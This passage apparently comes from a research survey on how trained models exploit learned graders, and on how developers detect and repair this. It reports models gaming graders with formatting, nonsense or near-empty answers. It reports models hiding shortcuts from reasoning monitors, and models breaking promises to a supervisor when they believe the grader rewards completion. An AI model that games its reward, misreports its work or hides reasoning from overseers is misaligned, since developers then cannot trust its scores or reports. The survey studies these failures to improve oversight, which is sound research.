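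The same model's score on HealthBench kept rising, so that benchmark did not reveal this problem. Like the training reward, HealthBench's rubrics mostly reward what an answer contains. A second benchmark can therefore confirm a mistaken impression if it defines quality the same way as the reward.

The panel's members are also models, and they matched human experts' verdicts on single criteria with a macro-F1 of 79 to 81 out of 100, about as well as human raters match one another. (Macro-F1 combines precision and recall and gives "met" and "not met" equal weight.) That comparison does not cover the panel's overall preferences, so doctors might mind the extra length less than the panel did. But the same three models reversed their preference without the rubric, so at least one of the two methods must be a poor measure of overall quality.

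### Questions with short answers

A grader's failures are easier to confirm when each question has a known answer. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes an accidental case from a project that trained models to admit when they don't know something. One model appeared to improve greatly on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, but only 6.7% of the answers that the GPT-4o grader marked correct contained the reference answer. The model had learned to write headings, bullet points, bold text and sections labelled "Key context", and this formatting led the grader to accept wrong answers.

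A search for the reference answer misses correct answers that are worded differently, so the true share of correct answers was probably somewhat higher than 6.7%. Still, this simple search exposed a failure that had looked like progress in the grader's scores. The team switched to a simpler grader for training and never saw the behaviour again.

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) shows how a lenient grader can remove a model's incentive to say "I don't know". The model gets a reward of 1 if the grader accepts its answer, 0 if the grader rejects it, and 0.5 for replying "I don't know". With an accurate grader, guessing earns more than 0.5 on average only if the model is right more than half the time. But one grader, Qwen3.5-9B, accepted 70% to 80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong. Guessing therefore earned about 0.75 on average, and the models trained with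 this grader learned to answer everything.

This is an exception to the earlier finding that a constant bias does little harm in training, because here answers compete with a fixed reward for declining to answer. The study also tests graders with a stricter cutoff, set so that they accept as many answers as are correct according to the answer key. Setting this cutoff requires some questions with known answers.

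### Shortcuts that a model stops mentioning

Developers can also look for reward hacking by reading a model's written reasoning, but this becomes less reliable if the reasoning affects the reward. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not used for any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

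If all these figures count the same shortcuts, shortcuts the model didn't mention became about four times as common. In a comparable run after Google stopped exposing the reasoning to the grader, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's explanation that pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions. A grader that scores both the work and the reasoning can therefore make its failures harder to find.

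### DeepSeekMath-V2: one model writes and grades the proofs

Shao and colleagues trained the grader and the proof writer from the same underlying model, in repeated rounds:

1. The grader learned to predict expert scores of 1, 0.5 or 0, as described earlier.
2. Experts also scored the grader's written analyses. A second grader learned from these scores to check whether the reported faults existed and justified the grade. Its verdict then became part of the first grader's reward, and the average quality of the analyses, by its own scoring, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.
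3. The proof writer started as a copy of the trained grader. It learned to write a proof followed by an assessment of that proof.
4. The new proofs, with labels, became training data for the grader. The next round started from a model that combined both skills.

For an answer in the right format, the proof writer's reward is

R = 0.76s + 0.24(1 − |s′ − s|)m

where s is the grader's score for the proof, s′ is the score the writer gives its own proof, and m is the quality of the writer's assessment. In the table, m is 1.

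| Proof | Grader's score | Writer's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Fatally flawed | 0 | 1 | 0.00 |
| Fatally flawed | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed, but the grader misses it | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Fatally flawed, but the grader misses it | 1 | 0 | 0.76 |

Admitting a flaw raises the writer's reward if the grader also found the flaw, but lowers it by 0.24 if the grader missed it. The second part of the reward therefore trains the writer to predict the grader's verdict, which is the same as honest self-assessment only when the grader is right.

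Shao and colleagues wanted a proof-writing model that would find and fix problems before submitting a proof. The untrained model tended to label its own proofs correct even when the separate grader easily found errors.

Experts labelled the new proofs at first, using the grader's analyses to find possible faults. In the last two rounds, an automatic process replaced the experts entirely. The grader analysed each proof many times, and further gradings checked every analysis that reported a fault. If these checks confirmed enough of the analyses with the lowest score, the proof got that score. If no analysis found a genuine fault, the proof got a 1. The process discarded unclear cases or left them for experts.

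Repeated analysis helps with faults that the grader detects only occasionally. If it detects a fault in 10% of attempts, 30 independent attempts will reveal it about 96% of the time. But a proof whose fault the grader never detects gets a label of 1, and the next grader is trained on that label. Shao and colleagues say that checks found the automatic labels to be well aligned with expert judgment, but they do not quantify the agreement.

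### Which of its results did experts check?

Some of the evidence for DeepSeekMath-V2 comes from its own grader.

| Test | Who graded it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 91 in-house competition problems | Its own grader | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects |
| 31 problems from the 2024 olympiad shortlist | Its own grader | Scores rose as the model revised its proofs |
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | Experts | 83.3%, with 5 of 6 problems solved |
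| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | Experts | 73.8%, with 4 of 6 solved |
| Putnam competition 2024 | Experts | 118 out of 120, with 11 of 12 solved |

The first comparison favours DeepSeekMath-V2, because GPT-5 and Gemini were not trained against its grader. On the shortlist problems, the grader gave higher scores to the model's top-rated proofs of its own than to its average proofs. Shao and colleagues take this as evidence that the model can tell good proofs from flawed ones. It could equally show that the model had learned to predict the grader, which its reward encouraged.

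The expert results are much stronger evidence. Each came from a long search in which the model wrote, graded and revised many proofs, and the experts assessed the highest-scoring one. Such a search tends to select proofs that the grader overrates, so if the model had learned to seriously exploit the grader, the search should have produced high-scoring proofs with obvious errors. But the experts judged 20 of the 24 problems fully solved, and the Putnam score was well above the best human score of 90.

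Experts also graded DeepSeekMath-V2 on IMO-ProofBench, where it beat DeepMind's gold-medal model on the basic problems and came close to it on the advanced ones. However, DeepSeek's own experts graded DeepSeekMath-V2, while DeepMind's experts had graded the other models.

These results show that a grader can remain useful after a model has trained against it, but they do not measure how often the grader is wrong. Shao and colleagues report that the fully solved problems passed all 64 gradings, and that the model usually identified the real faults in its unsuccessful proofs. Even if all 20 such passing proofs were correct, that would be consistent with an error rate of up to about 14%. The error rate on open problems could be quite different, because experts may find those proofs harder to confirm.

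### Searching for a proof that the grader accepts

A model can exploit a grader without any training if it keeps revising its work until the grader approves. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* calls the result a cognitive well: a wrong proof that both the writer and the grader treat as essentially correct. The writer and the grader are usually the same model, and each revision removes the faults that the grader can detect.

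The paper cites an earlier search system whose grader gave a perfect score five times in a row to solutions for 28 of 30 advanced olympiad problems, although most of those solutions were wrong. The paper attributes this to a loophole in the grader's prompt. For a new run of the same system, it reports only one such error, according to the DeepMind grader. That solution passed even though it was explicitly presented as incomplete, with only partial results proved.

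When a proof stalls, the new method picks out an unproved claim that the proof depends on. It removes the claim from the proof and gives it and its opposite to fresh copies of the model as separate problems. If a copy proves the opposite, the writer has a reason to abandon the approach. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the method scored 55% on the advanced problems. A version without this step scored 34.3%, even though it could use as much computing on each problem as the full method spent on its hardest one.

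The DeepMind grader produced those scores and the headline result of 87.6% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $9 per problem. The blind expert checks covered one run with Gemini 2.5 Pro and one with Gemini 3 Pro, so they support the method but do not directly confirm the 87.6%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, experts gave the new method more than double the earlier system's 24%, so its score was above 48%, reasonably close to the grader's 55%.

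The paper also compares three graders, all built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the 1,000 proofs with expert grades. A proof passes here if it scores at least 6 out of 7.

| Grader | Same category as experts | Bad proofs passed | Good proofs failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind grader with reference solution | 59.4% | 31.7% | 6.2% |
| Strict grader with three of the method's own attempts | 49.8% | 26.9% | 8.8% |
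| Strict grader alone | 28.1% | 17.2% | 26.1% |

The strict grader on its own agreed with experts least often, but it worked better inside the search than the version with sample attempts. Choosing between the two by their agreement with experts would therefore have made the search worse. If a grader wrongly fails a good proof, the search continues and often improves the proof, but if it wrongly passes a bad one, the search may stop with a wrong answer.

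### Models that act on what they think the grader rewards

In all these cases, comparing the grader's scores with better ones can reveal the problem. That comparison is less informative if a model behaves well because it believes a grader rewards good behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model acts the same as one that follows the developers' intentions.

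To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, with a different set for each copy. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the preferences were reversed. They used documents instead of putting this information in the prompt because a model might recognise a statement there as a test.

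The researchers then gave each copy a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could finish only by breaking that promise. The models came from an early and a late point in a training run for OpenAI's o3 that targeted only capabilities and included no safety training.

| Point in training | Promise broken when the grader rewards completion | Promise broken when the grader rewards honesty |
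|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 points to 78. The late model had broken the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the documents' main effect was to make it honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. That honesty could disappear if the model came to believe that the grader rewarded something else.

Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding tests, models increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users and developers during training. When the documents instead described conflicts among users, developers and an invented European law, the models' choices changed little. This makes it less likely that the models simply became more responsive to the documents.

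The method also gave the right result on short Python tasks. Three models had each been trained to please a known party, and each sided most strongly with that party. The average shift towards the grader's preferences was 86 points in a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to exploit its rewards, compared with 33 in the unmodified model.

The study's main results come from only one training run, the trend was stronger on some tests than on others, and the documents could have favoured one party without anyone noticing. The grader in the documents is an automatic code grader, so the study does not compare learned graders with other sources of reward. The results are also weak evidence about o3 as released, because OpenAI gave the versions studied no safety training.

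Reward-seeking also differs from reward hacking. A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives the example of a model that always skips difficult tests out of habit. That model exploits its reward without reasoning about a grader, whereas a reward-seeking model can do excellent work as long as the grader rewards it.

Reading the models' reasoning would not have reliably revealed the change. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the two o3 versions discussed the grader in 30% to 32% of cases but took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%, so they took at least some of those actions without mentioning it.

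### Checking with graders that training does not use

The Scale AI panel shows why it is useful to score answers with graders that have no part in the reward. The panel's scores levelled off while the training grader's scores showed no sign of a problem. Running such a panel periodically on a few hundred questions is affordable, although Mahmoud and colleagues note that using three leading models per check is too expensive for some developers.

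A grader used to check the training grader needs different instructions as well as a different developer. The panel models detected the weak grader's mistakes when they used the rubric, but they detected the decline in overall quality only when they graded without it. They may also share errors with the training grader, and Mahmoud and colleagues do not rule this out. The two training graders, which came from the same company, failed in similar ways. Grayzel's proof graders also failed in similar ways, even though they came from different developers.

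A grader kept out of training also stops being independent once developers act on its scores often enough. If they try 50 training methods and keep the one the grader scores highest, they select for the grader's errors, much as best-of-n sampling does. Experts or a new grader then need to check the final choice.

### Expert checks and early stopping

Experts are the best check on errors that models share. DeepSeek had experts assess the winning proofs, while in *Escaping the Cognitive Well* experts graded complete runs without knowing the automatic scores. Grading complete runs allows a direct comparison of expert and automatic scores. Assessing only the winning proofs takes less expert time and concentrates on the proofs most likely to be overrated. When a rubric supplies the reward, some experts should judge answers without using it, because experts who only check its criteria would miss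 the kind of decline that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

If reward-seeking is a concern, some of the checks should also use ordinary requests that do not look like tests. Even these checks would be inconclusive if the model assumes that someone may be grading it.

Regular expert checks can tell developers when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, which they call the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric in the model's prompt and have it write ten answers to each question. They then calculate how probable those answers are for the same model without the rubric:

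gap = average of (log-probability without the rubric − log-probability with it)

with each log-probability averaged over the words and word pieces in the answer. The gap is normally negative. It moves towards zero as the model learns to write, without the rubric, the answers it would write with it.

In the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97 over training, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The weak graders' own scores kept rising until the end or nearly the end, so they gave no signal to stop training.

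Stopping the medical run with the weak grader at its HealthBench peak would have preserved the quarter of the gain that it later lost. But that peak was still below the final score of the model trained with the strong grader, so stopping early only limits the damage from a poor grader. The gap also can't detect an incomplete rubric, because it measures how closely the model's answers resemble those the model writes when given the rubric. In both runs with the strong grader, the gap kept improving to the end, although the panel preferred the original model's answers when it judged without the rubric.

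### Repairing or retraining the grader

Developers can sometimes fix a grader once they know how a model exploits it. In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) describe an agent at Meta trained on tasks in a simulated smartphone. On tasks that required only a final message, the agent learned to fill the message with increasingly complex code, which led the language model inside the grader to accept wrong answers. The researchers added a check on the message's style and saw no further exploitation in follow-up experiments. The finished grader agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 attempts, but they do not report the agreement rate for the version that the agent exploited.

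Fixing one fault may leave others, as it did in the runs by Lyu and colleagues. Developers can instead try to prevent whole groups of exploits. *AgentTune* (2026), a training tool for AI agents, randomizes the grader's prompt each time so that a model cannot adapt to one wording. It also caps the score at 0.2 if an answer shares no words with the documents it should be based on. These measures need few resources, but a random prompt does not help with errors the grader makes under every prompt, and a model can get around the cap by copying a few words from the documents.

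Retraining the grader on more labelled examples can make it easier to exploit. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained a model on mathematics problems with known answers. A program compared each answer with the key, and a small language model rechecked the answers the program rejected. When the small model had not been retrained for grading, the trained model averaged 57.3 on six benchmarks, compared with 55.0 when the program graded alone.

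The researchers then trained the grader on labelled examples. On the answers that the program had rejected, its precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. But after about 450 steps of training the model with the improved grader, the rewards jumped while the true quality of the answers fell. The model had learned to submit a single character, such as an opening brace, or long stretches of nonsense. Its best average score before the collapse was 55.6.

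The untrained grader had a similar weakness. In a separate test, it accepted 23.6% of nearly empty answers, compared with 29.5% for the trained grader, but the model never exploited this weakness. Huang and colleagues suspect that their models were not capable enough to do so, in which case a stronger model might. One run without exploitation is therefore weak evidence that a grader is safe to use in another.

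A third grader, xVerify-3B, accepted only 0.2% of the nearly empty answers. It gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning that a misleading answer could influence. In a training run with this grader, the average reward stayed within 0.004 of the score from GPT-4o, whose verdicts closely matched people's. This makes verdict-only graders a good choice for comparing a final answer with a key, but they probably can't do enough reasoning to check a long proof.

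Calibration may help too. A grader is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it rates 70% likely to be correct are correct. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* adjusted a grader this way with about a hundred labels, and training with it improved a model as much as training with the answer key did. On 1,758 problems that the original model mostly failed, where an accurate reward matters most, the grader still helped but the answer key worked better.

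DeepSeek's grader kept learning from the current model's own proofs, unlike in the unsuccessful retraining by Huang and colleagues. These proofs give the grader examples of new mistakes as they appear, which a fixed set of labelled answers cannot provide. Shao and colleagues did not compare the two approaches directly, so it is unclear how much of their success comes from continuing to train the grader.

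The automatic labelling is still the weak point. Experts would have to grade a random sample of the proofs labelled correct to find out how many unnoticed errors enter the next round of training.
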